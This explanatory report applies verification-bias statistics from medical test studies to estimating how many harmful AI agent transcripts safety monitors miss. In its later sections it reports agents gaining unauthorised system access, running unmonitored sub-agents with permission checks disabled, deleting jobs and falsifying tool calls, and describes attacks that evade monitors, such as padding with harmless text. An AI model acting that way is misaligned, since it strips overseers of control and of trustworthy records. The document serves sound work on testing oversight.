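A refusal can also come from a filter that the evaluator doesn't control. Anthropic's filter returned empty responses to between 82% and 93% of the requests disguised as programs that Zhang and colleagues sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their scoring treats empty responses as refusals, so a two-way split between guard and model would have counted the filter's blocks as the model's refusals. They calculated the guard's share only for models they ran themselves, which had no such filter.

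Developers using Anthropic's service can now tell a guard's blocks from the model's own refusals. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the service returns the stop reason "refusal" when a classifier stops a response, whereas the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. Outsiders without such labels have to infer the source. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Hackett and Garraghan that inferred it from response times, error codes and writing style, with an F1 score of 0.98 (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect).

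Labels in a service's logs still don't show how much harm the guard prevents. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guard built for commercial use, warns that block rates don't estimate false-positive or miss rates, which require cases whose true status is known. The logs also lack the model's answers to blocked requests. To estimate the guard's benefit on real traffic, an operator would have to run a sample of those requests through the unguarded model and judge the answers without releasing them.

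## Verification bias in medical tests and how it is corrected

Running a sample of blocked requests through the unguarded model would show how often the monitor was right to block. It would not show how many harmful requests got through, because nobody checks most of the requests the monitor passes. Medical researchers have the same gap when only patients who test positive get the confirming examination. The test's sensitivity comes out too high if they calculate it from those patients alone, because most of the missed cases never enter the data. This error is called partial verification bias.

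*Understanding the direction of bias in studies of diagnostic test accuracy* (2013) lists verification bias as one of five biases, along with spectrum bias. The other three also concern the reference standard. In differential verification, researchers use different reference standards for different patients. In incorporation bias, the test result helps determine the diagnosis. The third arises because the reference standard is sometimes wrong.

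### Prostate biopsies after a raised PSA

Doctors screen men for prostate cancer by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, but they need a biopsy to confirm it. Punglia, D'Amico and colleagues (2003) re-examined data on 6,691 men from a screening study in St. Louis in *Effect of verification bias on screening for prostate cancer*. Only 705 of the men (11%) had had a biopsy. According to Karr (2003), in *Lowdown on PSA levels*, these men had a PSA above 2.6 nanograms per millilitre, a suspicious rectal examination, or both. So a man who had cancer but a low PSA and a normal examination would almost never appear in the data as a missed case.

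Punglia and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the biopsied men, relating cancer to PSA, age, race, family history and the result of the rectal examination. They then used the model to estimate how likely each man without a biopsy was to have cancer. After this correction, they estimated that the test, at the usual threshold of 4.1, missed 82% of cancers in men under 60 (a sensitivity of 18%) and 65% in older men (a sensitivity of 35%).

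The correction also raised the AUROC for men under 60 from 0.69 to 0.86. It can raise AUROC while lowering sensitivity because it adds back both the men whose cancers the test missed and a much larger group, the healthy men with low readings whom the test had classified correctly.

A later trial, reported in *Operating characteristics of prostate specific antigen in men*, offers a partial check. Doctors recommended a biopsy to every man still free of cancer after seven years, whatever his PSA. About 65% of the 8,575 men analysed had at least one biopsy. At a threshold of 4.1, sensitivity was 20.5%, which supports the finding that the test misses most cancers. The AUROC was 0.68, well below 0.86. However, the trial had admitted only men with a PSA of 3.0 or lower, which left out many of the cancers the test finds most easily.

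### The correction step by step

Punglia's model is a more complex version of a method that Begg and Greenes published in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the simple version with 500 hypothetical patients who have a scan for cancer.

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
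| Had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancer found | 50 | 5 |
| Share of biopsies with cancer | 66.7% | 12.5% |
| Estimated cancers among all patients | 67 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans, so the cancers the scan missed are badly undercounted. The correction takes the cancer rate among the biopsied patients in each group and applies it to the whole group. That gives an estimated 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among the rest, for a sensitivity of 67 out of 117, or 57%. The same correction raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

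The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive test given disease, which researchers cannot measure directly when they have not checked everyone. The theorem lets them calculate it from the reverse probability, that of disease given the test result:

P(positive | disease) = P(disease | positive) × P(positive) ÷ P(disease)

Everybody had the test, so P(positive) is known. P(disease) is the sum of the diseased people with positive and with negative results. Let N₊ and N₋ be the numbers of people who test positive and negative, and let p₊ and p₋ be the shares of checked people in each group who have the disease. Then:

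corrected sensitivity = N₊p₊ ÷ (N₊p₊ + N₋p₋)

The weak point is p₋, which in the example comes from 40 people but is applied to 400. This is valid only if, among people with the same test result, the decision to check someone is unrelated to whether they have the disease. If doctors also considered a recorded trait, such as age, researchers can estimate the number of cases in each age group and add them up. If doctors acted on something unrecorded, such as how ill a patient looked, the corrected figure will be wrong too. de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, point out that researchers cannot test this assumption with the data they have, because the information they would need is missing. Punglia and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness in their study.

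In *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Arifin and Yusof (2022) analyze data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Doctors sent 30% of those with a positive scan for angiography, the invasive reference standard, but only 3.5% of those with a negative one. One correction method lowered the scan's estimated sensitivity from 97.5% to 82% and raised its specificity from 14% to 59%. Another method, which allows the disease itself to influence who gets checked, put sensitivity at 71%, and the data don't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

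The correction also requires a count of the people who were never checked. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* describes a study of whether doctors and nurses could judge jaundice in newborns by eye. The study included only babies who were already going to have a blood test, and the staff had decided who needed one partly by looking at the babies. Sensitivity was 97% and specificity 19%. Nobody can correct those figures without knowing how many babies the staff looked at and sent home without a test. Similarly, an operator who keeps only flagged transcripts cannot correct the monitor's figures without a count of the unflagged ones.

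Partial verification does not change the diagnostic odds ratio. In the example of 500 patients, the ratio is 14 both before and after the correction, because the correction multiplies the counts for all patients with the same test result by the same factor. The ratio therefore cannot be used to detect verification bias, since a study can have the right odds ratio and a sensitivity that is 34 percentage points too high.

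### A monitor that flags 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 transcripts of an AI agent's work and flags 1,000. Human reviewers read all the flagged transcripts and find misbehaviour in 200. They also read 1,000 transcripts drawn at random from the 99,000 unflagged ones and find misbehaviour in 2.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 1,000 | 99,000 |
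| Reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bad transcripts found | 200 | 2 |
| Estimated bad transcripts in total | 200 | 198 |

The reviewers know of 202 bad transcripts, and the monitor flagged 200 of them, so the naive catch rate is 99%. But each unflagged transcript in the sample represents 99 unflagged transcripts in the whole set, so the 2 bad ones represent 198. The corrected catch rate is 200 out of an estimated 398, or 50%. The naive false-positive rate, by contrast, makes the monitor look worse than it is. The monitor flagged 800 of the 1,798 harmless transcripts that the reviewers read, or 44%, but those 800 are only 0.8% of the estimated 99,602 harmless transcripts in the whole set.

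The random draw matters as much as the formula. In the medical examples, the assumption about who gets checked may be false, but here the reviewers made it true by picking transcripts at random. Suppose they had instead read 1,000 unflagged transcripts that users had complained about, and 20 were bad. The formula would then give 1,980 missed transcripts and a catch rate of 9%, even though the monitor was the same.

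Even with a random draw, the 50% estimate is very imprecise. Finding 2 bad transcripts in 1,000 gives an exact 95% interval of 0.024% to 0.72% for the true rate, which means between 24 and 713 missed transcripts and a catch rate between 22% and 89%. If the reviewers had found one bad transcript instead of two, the estimate would have been 67%, and with three it would have been 40%.

Finding no missed transcripts would give an estimated catch rate of 100%, which would be misleading. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact limit for this case. Here, that limit allows for about 360 missed transcripts, so the catch rate could still be as low as 36%.

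This problem has affected published medical studies. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, in which the corrected sensitivity was 100% because none of the examined women who had tested negative had the disease. A single case among them would have lowered the figure to 70%. Punglia's AUROC of 0.86 has the same weakness. About 2,300 of the men under 60 had a PSA below 0.9, and the few biopsies among them apparently found no cancer. Cronin and Vickers calculate that finding a single cancer in that group would have cut the AUROC to 0.78, and they estimate from the later trial that the group contained well over 100 cancers.

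They also ran simulations with 5,000 patients, a tenth of whom had the reference standard test. The corrected AUROC was right on average, but individual results ranged from 0.58 to 0.86 when the true value was 0.75. The estimate was about as precise as one from a study of 100 patients who had all been checked. The number of missed cases found limits precision, and a good monitor misses few cases.

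### Choosing which unflagged transcripts to review

The obvious way to narrow the interval is to review more unflagged transcripts. If the reviewers read 10,000 of them and found 20 bad ones, the interval would shrink to about 40% to 62%, but the review would take ten times as much work.

Stratified sampling may provide some of the needed precision without extra reviews. Most monitors give each transcript a score, and a transcript just below the threshold is more likely to be bad than one with a score near zero. Reviewers can divide the unflagged transcripts into groups by score, sample some groups more heavily, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of reviews. It makes each group's share of the reviews proportional to the group's size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of bad transcripts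 in the group.

Suppose that 180 of the 198 missed transcripts are among the 9,000 with the highest scores below the threshold.

| | 9,000 highest scores | Other 90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed transcripts | 180 (2%) | 18 (0.02%) |
| Expected reviews, simple random sample of 1,000 | 91 | 909 |
| Reviews, Neyman allocation | 500 | 500 |
| Transcripts that each review stands for | 18 | 180 |

The standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from 139 to 79. Achieving the same reduction with random sampling alone would take a sample of about 3,000. With the approximate interval that Tang and colleagues use, the range for the catch rate narrows from 20–80% to about 32–69%.

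This gain is fragile. Nine times out of ten, the 500 reviews of low-scoring transcripts would find none of the 18 bad ones, and the usual formula would then assign that group zero uncertainty. The rest of the time, each bad transcript found would add 180 to the estimate. The reviewers also don't know in advance where the misses are. If the monitor can't detect some kind of misbehaviour, the transcripts that contain it may have the lowest scores.

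Tang and colleagues found much smaller gains. They studied algorithms that search medical records for patients with a given condition. Doctors can read the chart of every patient the algorithm selects, but only a sample of the rest. In their design, doctors first review a random pilot sample and switch to Neyman allocation only if the pilot suggests it would help enough. In simulations, the design reduced the error by about 4% when missed cases were strongly concentrated among patients with high risk scores. In real records of breast cancer recurrence, it did not consistently beat a simple random sample. Even an ideal allocation, based on the true answers for every patient, would have cut the variance by only 7% to 19%, so the missed cases in these records were far less concentrated than in the invented example.

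In the same simulations, correcting for the sampling made a bigger difference than refining the sampling method. Analysing only the reviewed charts overstated sensitivity by 13 percentage points on average. With the right weights, either sampling method reduced the error to about half a point.

Monitors may gain more from stratification than these algorithms did, because their misses are rarer and their scores can still help locate them. In Karne's test of Latent Guard, a request that Gemma answered typically scored below the threshold but above 90% of harmless prompts. An operator could also group transcripts by the score of a second monitor, which might catch failures that the first rates as safe. With either method, every unflagged transcript must have a known, nonzero chance of selection, or the weights will not correct the bias.

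### Different checks for different cases

Researchers often give the remaining patients an easier check rather than none. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of whether patients who can fully straighten an injured elbow can safely skip an X-ray. Patients who could not straighten it were due to have an X-ray. The others got a telephone call after 7 to 10 days and came back for an X-ray only if their answers raised concern. A small fracture that healed on its own would count as a fracture in the first group but not in the second.

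As it happened, 181 patients who could straighten the elbow had an X-ray anyway, in breach of the protocol. De Groot and colleagues used them to correct the results as if X-rays were the only reference standard. The probability that a patient who passed the test had no fracture fell below 97%, the minimum the researchers wanted. (The correction assumes that those 181 were typical, which is doubtful if doctors X-rayed the elbows that worried them.)

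The direction of this bias depends on the disease. According to *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a test looks better than it is if cases can clear up before the follow-up, and worse if new cases can appear before then. Overestimation seems to be more common in practice. Among the 184 studies that Lijmer and colleagues reviewed, diagnostic odds ratios were on average 2.2 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.3) in studies that used different reference standards for positive and negative results as in the others.

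The equivalent for monitors is to have people read the flagged transcripts and a judge model read the unflagged ones, which is tempting because there are far more unflagged transcripts. Suppose the judge reads all 99,000 unflagged transcripts in the example, identifies half of the 198 bad ones and makes no other mistakes. The monitor's catch rate then appears to be 67% (200 out of 299) instead of 50%. The failures the monitor missed are probably subtle, so the judge is more likely to miss them too. For medical tests, de Groot and colleagues recommend reporting the results for each reference standard separately. An evaluator of monitors can do better by also having people read a random sample of the transcripts the judge read.

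### When the test helps to decide the truth

Incorporation bias occurs when the test being evaluated is part of the reference standard. Doctors commonly diagnose acute pancreatitis when a patient has two of three features, one of which is a high level of the enzyme amylase or lipase. A study of those enzymes that uses this definition will find that they detect pancreatitis well.

It can also happen when the reviewers who make the final diagnosis see the result of a test being evaluated. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* gives the example of a study of a blood test for heart failure. Two cardiologists made the final diagnoses from the patients' records without seeing the blood test, but the records did include the chest X-ray. The study then reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Lijmer and colleagues found a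 fairly small effect overall, with a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 1.3 (1.0 to 1.9) for studies whose reviewers knew the test result.

People who review flagged transcripts usually know that the monitor flagged them, and may also see its explanation. If that persuades them to call borderline transcripts bad, the monitor's count of true positives rises. The evaluator can prevent this by mixing flagged and unflagged transcripts and hiding the monitor's verdicts until the reviewers have decided.

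The problem is more serious when the monitor and the judge are the same language model or closely related ones. Any failure that both miss counts as harmless, so it is left out of the catch rate. This bias only makes the monitor look better, so a monitor that scores badly against such a judge is probably bad.

### When the reference standard is wrong

Even a single, independent reference standard makes mistakes. The St. Louis biopsies usually took five to eight small cores of tissue, and a needle can miss a tumour. For a judge model that labels transcripts, let *s* be its catch rate, *f* its false-positive rate, π the true share of bad transcripts and *q* the share that it labels bad. Some of the labels are correct and some are false alarms, so:

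*q* = *s*π + *f*(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the true share from the apparent one:

π = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen derived this in 1978 for screening tests, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models used as judges.

When bad transcripts are rare, the judge's false alarms cause most of the error in the estimated catch rate. Suppose that a judge reads the 99,000 unflagged transcripts, recognises all 198 bad ones, and wrongly labels 1% of the others bad. It labels 1,186 transcripts bad in total, and the monitor's catch rate appears to be 14%. The formula recovers the true figure of 198 only if the evaluator knows the judge's false-positive rate almost exactly. Assuming a rate of 0.9% would give 298 missed transcripts, and assuming 1.2% would give a number slightly below zero. To measure a rate of 1% to within a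 tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 38,000 harmless transcripts. Checking only the transcripts that the judge labels bad would be far less work, since there would be about 12 in a random sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the bad transcripts that the judge misses.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated the same problem in radiology, where researchers use language models to turn written reports into labels for testing diagnostic AI. They generated 10,000 cases and varied the accuracy of the labels between 90% and 100%. With 1,000 diseased cases and a labelling model that caught them all but had a specificity of 90%, there were 900 false labels of disease. A perfect diagnostic model then agreed with only 1,000 of 1,900 positive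 labels and appeared to have a sensitivity of 53%. (The abstract attributes the 53% to a specificity of 95%, but the results section and the arithmetic both give 90%. At 95%, it would be 69%.)

When 90% of cases were diseased, the pattern reversed. A labelling model that missed 10% of the diseased cases made the perfect model's specificity appear to be 53%. An evaluator should therefore worry more about a judge that misses harm when the test set is mostly attacks, and more about one that flags harmless content when the test set is mostly ordinary traffic.

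In these random simulations, the labelling model and the diagnostic model made their mistakes independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the bias can reverse and make the diagnostic model look better than it is, as it does when a monitor and its judge are related. A low score against an imperfect judge can therefore result from a poor monitor or a poor judge, and a high score can result from mistakes the two share.

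### When a judge saves human work

A judge model is cheap, but correcting for its errors also takes human labels. Choi and colleagues asked when calibrating a judge takes fewer human labels than checking the answers directly. They had eight models answer test questions and judge one another's answers, which made 56 pairs of judge and answering model. On a text benchmark, the judge saved human labels in only 6 pairs, even assuming it could judge an unlimited number of answers. On a benchmark with images, it saved no labels in any pair.

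Although Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers by hand. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would be about 81% accurate without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Such a judge never labels an answer bad, so *s* and *f* are both 0%, and the formula divides by zero. The smaller the gap between *s* and *f*, the more the formula magnifies any error in measuring them.

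The judge also has to be calibrated on cases like those it will be used on, because its catch rate, like a monitor's, depends on the case mix. If an evaluator measures *s* on blatant failures and then applies it to unflagged transcripts, where the monitor has already removed most of the blatant ones, the formula will underestimate how many failures the monitor missed. Human labels on a random sample of the unflagged transcripts avoid this problem, but they are also most of what the evaluator needs for the direct estimate.

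### Learning from selected labels

In machine learning, verification bias is part of the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe. The problem affects both training and evaluation. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict which patients would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed, using electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Only patients whom doctors had sent for catheterisation, an invasive examination of the arteries, had labels.

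Among such patients, the models had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77. Among patients who had no further heart tests, the models' AUROCs for predicting serious heart problems in the next 30 days were 0.38 to 0.48. The two outcomes differ, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret, but an AUROC below 0.5 means that the models tended to rank the patients in the wrong order.

Schubert and colleagues attribute this to how doctors choose whom to examine. Some heart disease does not show on an ECG. Doctors catheterise a patient with a normal ECG only if something else is alarming, such as symptoms or a blood test, so the catheterised patients with normal ECGs are unusually likely to be ill. A model given only the ECG can learn that a normal one is a sign of illness, which is true only among the patients it was trained on. Models trained on kinds of heart attack that do show on an ECG performed better,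 with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71.

A developer who trains a monitor on transcripts that people reviewed could make the same mistake. Suppose reviewers read whatever an older monitor flagged, plus any harmless-looking transcripts that users complained about. The harmless-looking transcripts in the training data would then be more likely to be bad than harmless-looking transcripts in general, and a new monitor that couldn't see the complaints might learn to treat ordinary transcripts as suspicious. Testing it on more transcripts chosen in the same way would not reveal the error, but testing it on a random sample of unflagged transcripts would, provided that reviewers had found enough bad ones in the sample.

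## How AI companies test the monitors on their own agents

An AI company can record what its own agents do, so it could have people read a random sample of the transcripts its monitor passed. Anthropic describes some work of this kind in its April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, mainly from training and testing. They picked a substantial minority of these at random or by other methods that did not depend on a model's scores, and they found few important misses. Anthropic gave no counts, so outsiders cannot calculate a catch rate.

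GovAI reviews the published evidence on monitors for agents that do a company's everyday work, which is mostly of two other kinds. Companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to show what a misaligned agent might do. They also check whether the monitor flagged misbehaviour that employees noticed themselves. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about this monitoring.

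### Reading transcripts after the agent has acted

GovAI's report is about offline monitoring, in which a model reads a transcript after the agent has acted. People review what it flags and decide how to respond. Offline monitoring cannot stop an action, so it protects mainly against harm that the company can still undo.

In April, Anthropic ran two such monitors. One read only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, and covered all the reasoning from the most common agent software. The other also read the agent's inputs. It sampled 25% of the exchanges in which an agent using that software performed an action, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. A second stage removed common false alarms and summarised the rest, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the company's next report,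 lists the same sampling rates.

A monitor that samples 25% of exchanges reads more than 25% of harmful actions, because each new prompt to an agent normally repeats the earlier part of the session. If a harmful action appears in the text of ten exchanges, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one of them. At a 0.2% sampling rate, the chance is 2%.

OpenAI's monitor processed tens of millions of internal coding transcripts in five months, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff. No real conversation triggered the highest-level alert, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. This is reassuring only if the monitor would have recognised scheming, and there are no real cases on which to test that.

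### Agreement with employees' reports

OpenAI's monitor flagged every failure that employees reported. The share it flagged would be a fair estimate of its catch rate if employees noticed failures at random but, as GovAI pointed out, they may notice only the obvious ones.

Suppose agents misbehave 1,000 times, 200 times blatantly and 800 times subtly. Employees report 50 of the blatant cases and none of the subtle ones. A monitor that catches every blatant case and a quarter of the subtle ones would flag all 50 reported cases but only 40% of the total. OpenAI says that its monitor also found incidents that nobody had reported. Those incidents show that the monitor notices some things employees don't, but they provide no information about failures that both missed.

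The list of known failures also depends on how thoroughly people search for them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed on July 30, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. While assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic staff later came across a set of transcripts that the company's search for such incidents had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January. A catch rate calculated from the July list would have omitted it.

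### One monitor on eight sets of cases

Evaluators know which transcripts are harmful when they use synthetic attacks, but the catch rate depends on how the attacks are written. Anthropic tested two versions of its second monitor, an older one that gave a verdict immediately and a newer one that reasons first. The test sets include attacks from red-teaming, in which people look for a system's weaknesses.

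| Test cases | Flagged, immediate verdict | Flagged, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Attacks by staff in a red-teaming exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real transcripts of reckless or insecure behaviour | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Benchmark runs in which Mythos Preview achieved a harmful side objective | 70% | 93% |
| Attacks from a hard benchmark | 90% | 87% |
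| The same attacks after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 68% | 63% |
| The same, with another 200,000 harmless tokens afterwards | 5% | 32% |
| The best strategy a METR red-teamer found | about 0% | about 0% |

The newer monitor's catch rate ranges from about 0% to 100%, depending on the row. The first row alone would be a poor estimate of everyday performance, just as a medical study that recruited only severe cases would be a poor guide to typical patients. The last row is also a poor estimate, because a person spent three weeks looking for weaknesses, and Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to exploit the known ones without being told about them. Anthropic also considers the row with harmless text on both sides less realistic than the others, since in practice the monitor reads a long session many times as it grows.

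When the monitor was allowed to reason first, its score on the synthetic transcripts rose to 100%, but it caught one fewer of the real ones. That difference could easily be due to chance. With 5 of 7 caught, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 29% to 96%, so there are too few real transcripts to confirm or contradict the improvement.

Whoever builds a synthetic set also has to decide what counts as harmful. Anthropic's other monitor, which reads only the agent's output, flagged 72% of a set of synthetic reasoning passages. In some of the passages it missed, the agent considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Anthropic counts these as misses because it wants to know about such thoughts, but an evaluator who cared only about actions would leave them out and report a higher catch rate.

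### From a harmful transcript to an escalation

A flag is useful only if the transcript reaches a person who acts on it. The next table shows 1,000 harmful transcripts passing through a pipeline with invented rates.

| Step | Share that gets through | Transcripts left |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the transcript | 80% | 800 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 720 |
| Later filters keep it | 60% | 432 |
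| A person reviews it | 90% | 389 |
| The reviewer escalates it | 80% | 311 |

The company could truthfully report that its monitor flags 90% of the attacks it reads, yet only 31% of harmful transcripts lead to any response. Raising the flag rate to 99% would increase that share to just 34%, whereas filters that kept 90% of harmful transcripts would increase it to 47%. Multiplying the rates gives the right result only if each rate describes the transcripts that passed the previous steps. If the company tests its filters on blatant attacks but the monitor also flags subtle ones, the result will probably be too high.

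Companies would report most of these rates if they followed GovAI's first three recommendations. GovAI asks for the fraction of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the fraction of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review, and the fraction of those that reviewers escalate. It also asks for the time between an attack and its detection, because an agent can keep acting until an offline monitor detects the attack. It asks companies to make synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones, since otherwise the review and escalation rates would be poor estimates of how the pipeline and its reviewers handle real attacks.

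Monitoring has missed real cases at several of these steps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on what outside evaluators could check inside AI companies, cites OpenAI's statement that less than 0.1% of traffic goes unmonitored. But internal OpenAI models later caused a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company's monitors missed it because they did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations involved. The agents had also learned to falsify their tool calls, so the transcripts no longer matched what they did. The share of traffic monitored can be a very misleading measure of coverage. If half of all harmful actions occur in the unmonitored 0.1%, the first rate in the table is 50%, not 99.9%.

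Anthropic has had similar gaps. According to the blogger's account of the August report, an agent launched sub-agents on a computing cluster with sensitive resources, with permission checks switched off. None of the sub-agents were monitored, and staff found out only because one deleted a large number of jobs. In two earlier incidents, Mythos Preview also deleted cluster jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both, but neither flag reached a researcher, probably because the second stage prioritises more dangerous behaviour.

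That second stage discards 95% of what the second monitor flags. GovAI complains that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of those attacks reach human review. The April update does report one small test. Anthropic mixed five red-team transcripts into a day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four. With so few cases, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Anthropic also updates these filters regularly without measuring the effect on the catch rate.

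Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that people had sometimes dismissed correctly flagged training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Those reviewers were judging training tasks rather than agents' everyday work, so the error rate may differ, but human review is the last step of the pipeline and needs testing too.

### Whether repeated attempts make up for misses

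Anthropic argues that a misaligned model that attacked at all would probably attack more than once, which would give the monitors several chances to catch it. If each attempt had the invented 31% chance of being escalated, ten independent attempts would lead to at least one escalation 98% of the time. But the attempts may not be independent. For example, if an agent works entirely in the 20% of traffic that nobody monitors, more attempts don't make an escalation more likely. When all ten attempts are either monitored or unmonitored together, the chance of at least one escalation falls to 79%. The sub-agents in the August report were all unmonitored for the same reason.

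Anthropic supports its argument with a calculation in which copies of a model decide independently whether to attack, at the rate that makes exactly one attack most likely. The chance of either no attack or at least two is then about 63%. However, that includes a 37% chance of no attack. If any attack happens, exactly one is still more likely than two or more, by 58% to 42%. Two or more attacks become more likely than one only when the average number of attacks exceeds about 1.3.

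### Real and synthetic cases for auto mode

Anthropic has tested the action monitor in Claude Code's auto mode, which is not an offline monitor, on both real and synthetic cases. It missed 17% of 52 real actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 8% to 30% and 4% to 7%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The difference may have little to do with one set being real, because the sets contain different kinds of failure. In the real cases, the agent was overeager and went further than the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Catching a synthetic data leak may seldom require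 judging what the user agreed to. Anthropic also used the real cases to tune the monitor's first stage and to choose what the monitor reads, so the 17% may be somewhat optimistic.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode, used tasks that deliberately left unclear how much the user had permitted. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, or 81%. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 never reached the monitor. Auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the project, and the study identifies these edits as a particular cause of the misses. The monitor missed 64 of the 91 harmful actions that did reach it, or 70%. The tasks concentrate on the kind of ambiguity behind most of the real misses, so the 81% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

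Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode. The comparison leaves out any harm that the pipeline failed to flag in either group. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approve actions manually may give their agents different work.

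### Failures inserted into real sessions

A well-behaved agent provides few real failures to test a monitor on. Estimating a catch rate of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 140 failures. If the agent fails once in 100,000 sessions, the company needs about 14 million sessions to collect that many, and somebody has to find the failures without relying on the monitor. If the next model fails half as often, the company needs twice as many sessions for the same precision.

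For *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), the AI safety company Apollo Research took real coding sessions and had a language model insert a failure into each, as a compromise between real and synthetic cases. The failures were exposed passwords and keys, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions, and a broad group of safety and security problems. A filter then removed sessions that no longer seemed plausible, for example because a tool had returned a result the agent never requested. Sixteen language models rated the remaining 2,904 sessions for severity from 1 to 10.

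An operator can turn such ratings into flags by setting a threshold, but models rate the same session very differently. In one session, an agent was asked only to fix a bug and write tests, but it ran a full production pipeline and made changes to live data that were hard to reverse. Apollo's reference rating for the session was 8, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated it 2, Claude Opus 4.8 rated it 5 and GPT-5.5 rated it 7. With a threshold of 7, only GPT-5.5 would have flagged the session.

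The reference ratings come from several models that were told what the inserted failure was. Apollo staff checked 100 sessions and agreed with the ratings in 99. Apollo still warns of circularity, because a monitor scores well by agreeing with other language models. The ratings from Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 matched each other more closely (a rank correlation of 0.93) than any model's ratings matched the reference. If related models also helped set the reference, these two could make the same mistakes as the reference and have them scored as correct.

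Inserting failures lets developers give every monitor the same cases, whatever any target model would have done. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. They rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. Because both judged identical commands, the agent's behaviour cannot explain the gap, although subtler commands might have produced a smaller one. Developers can also use inserted failures to retest a monitor after changing it. Apollo inserted attacks into real sessions to test Anthropic's auto mode monitor. Anthropic then improved the monitor and had Apollo retest it, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

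The drawback is that the mix of cases depends on what the people inserting the failures chose to include. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Real failures could be easier or harder to catch. An inserted deletion may stand out because nothing earlier in the session leads up to it, whereas an overeager agent often reaches a harmful action through a series of reasonable steps. Apollo also told its monitors which of the five kinds of failure to look for, which an operator usually wouldn't know.

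Only 45 of Apollo's 2,904 sessions have the top severity rating, because the most serious failures are the hardest to insert convincingly into an ordinary coding session. This method therefore gives operators little evidence about how a monitor would handle the worst cases, and real incidents provide even less.

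## What happens to a monitor's score when the language model changes

A company that has tested a monitor may replace the model it watches a few months later and keep the monitor. A probe reads the model's activations, which are different in the new model, so it can give a different verdict on the same prompt. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning can also do better or worse, because the new model may write out its reasoning more or less fully, or misbehave in different ways.

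### Probes left in place after an update

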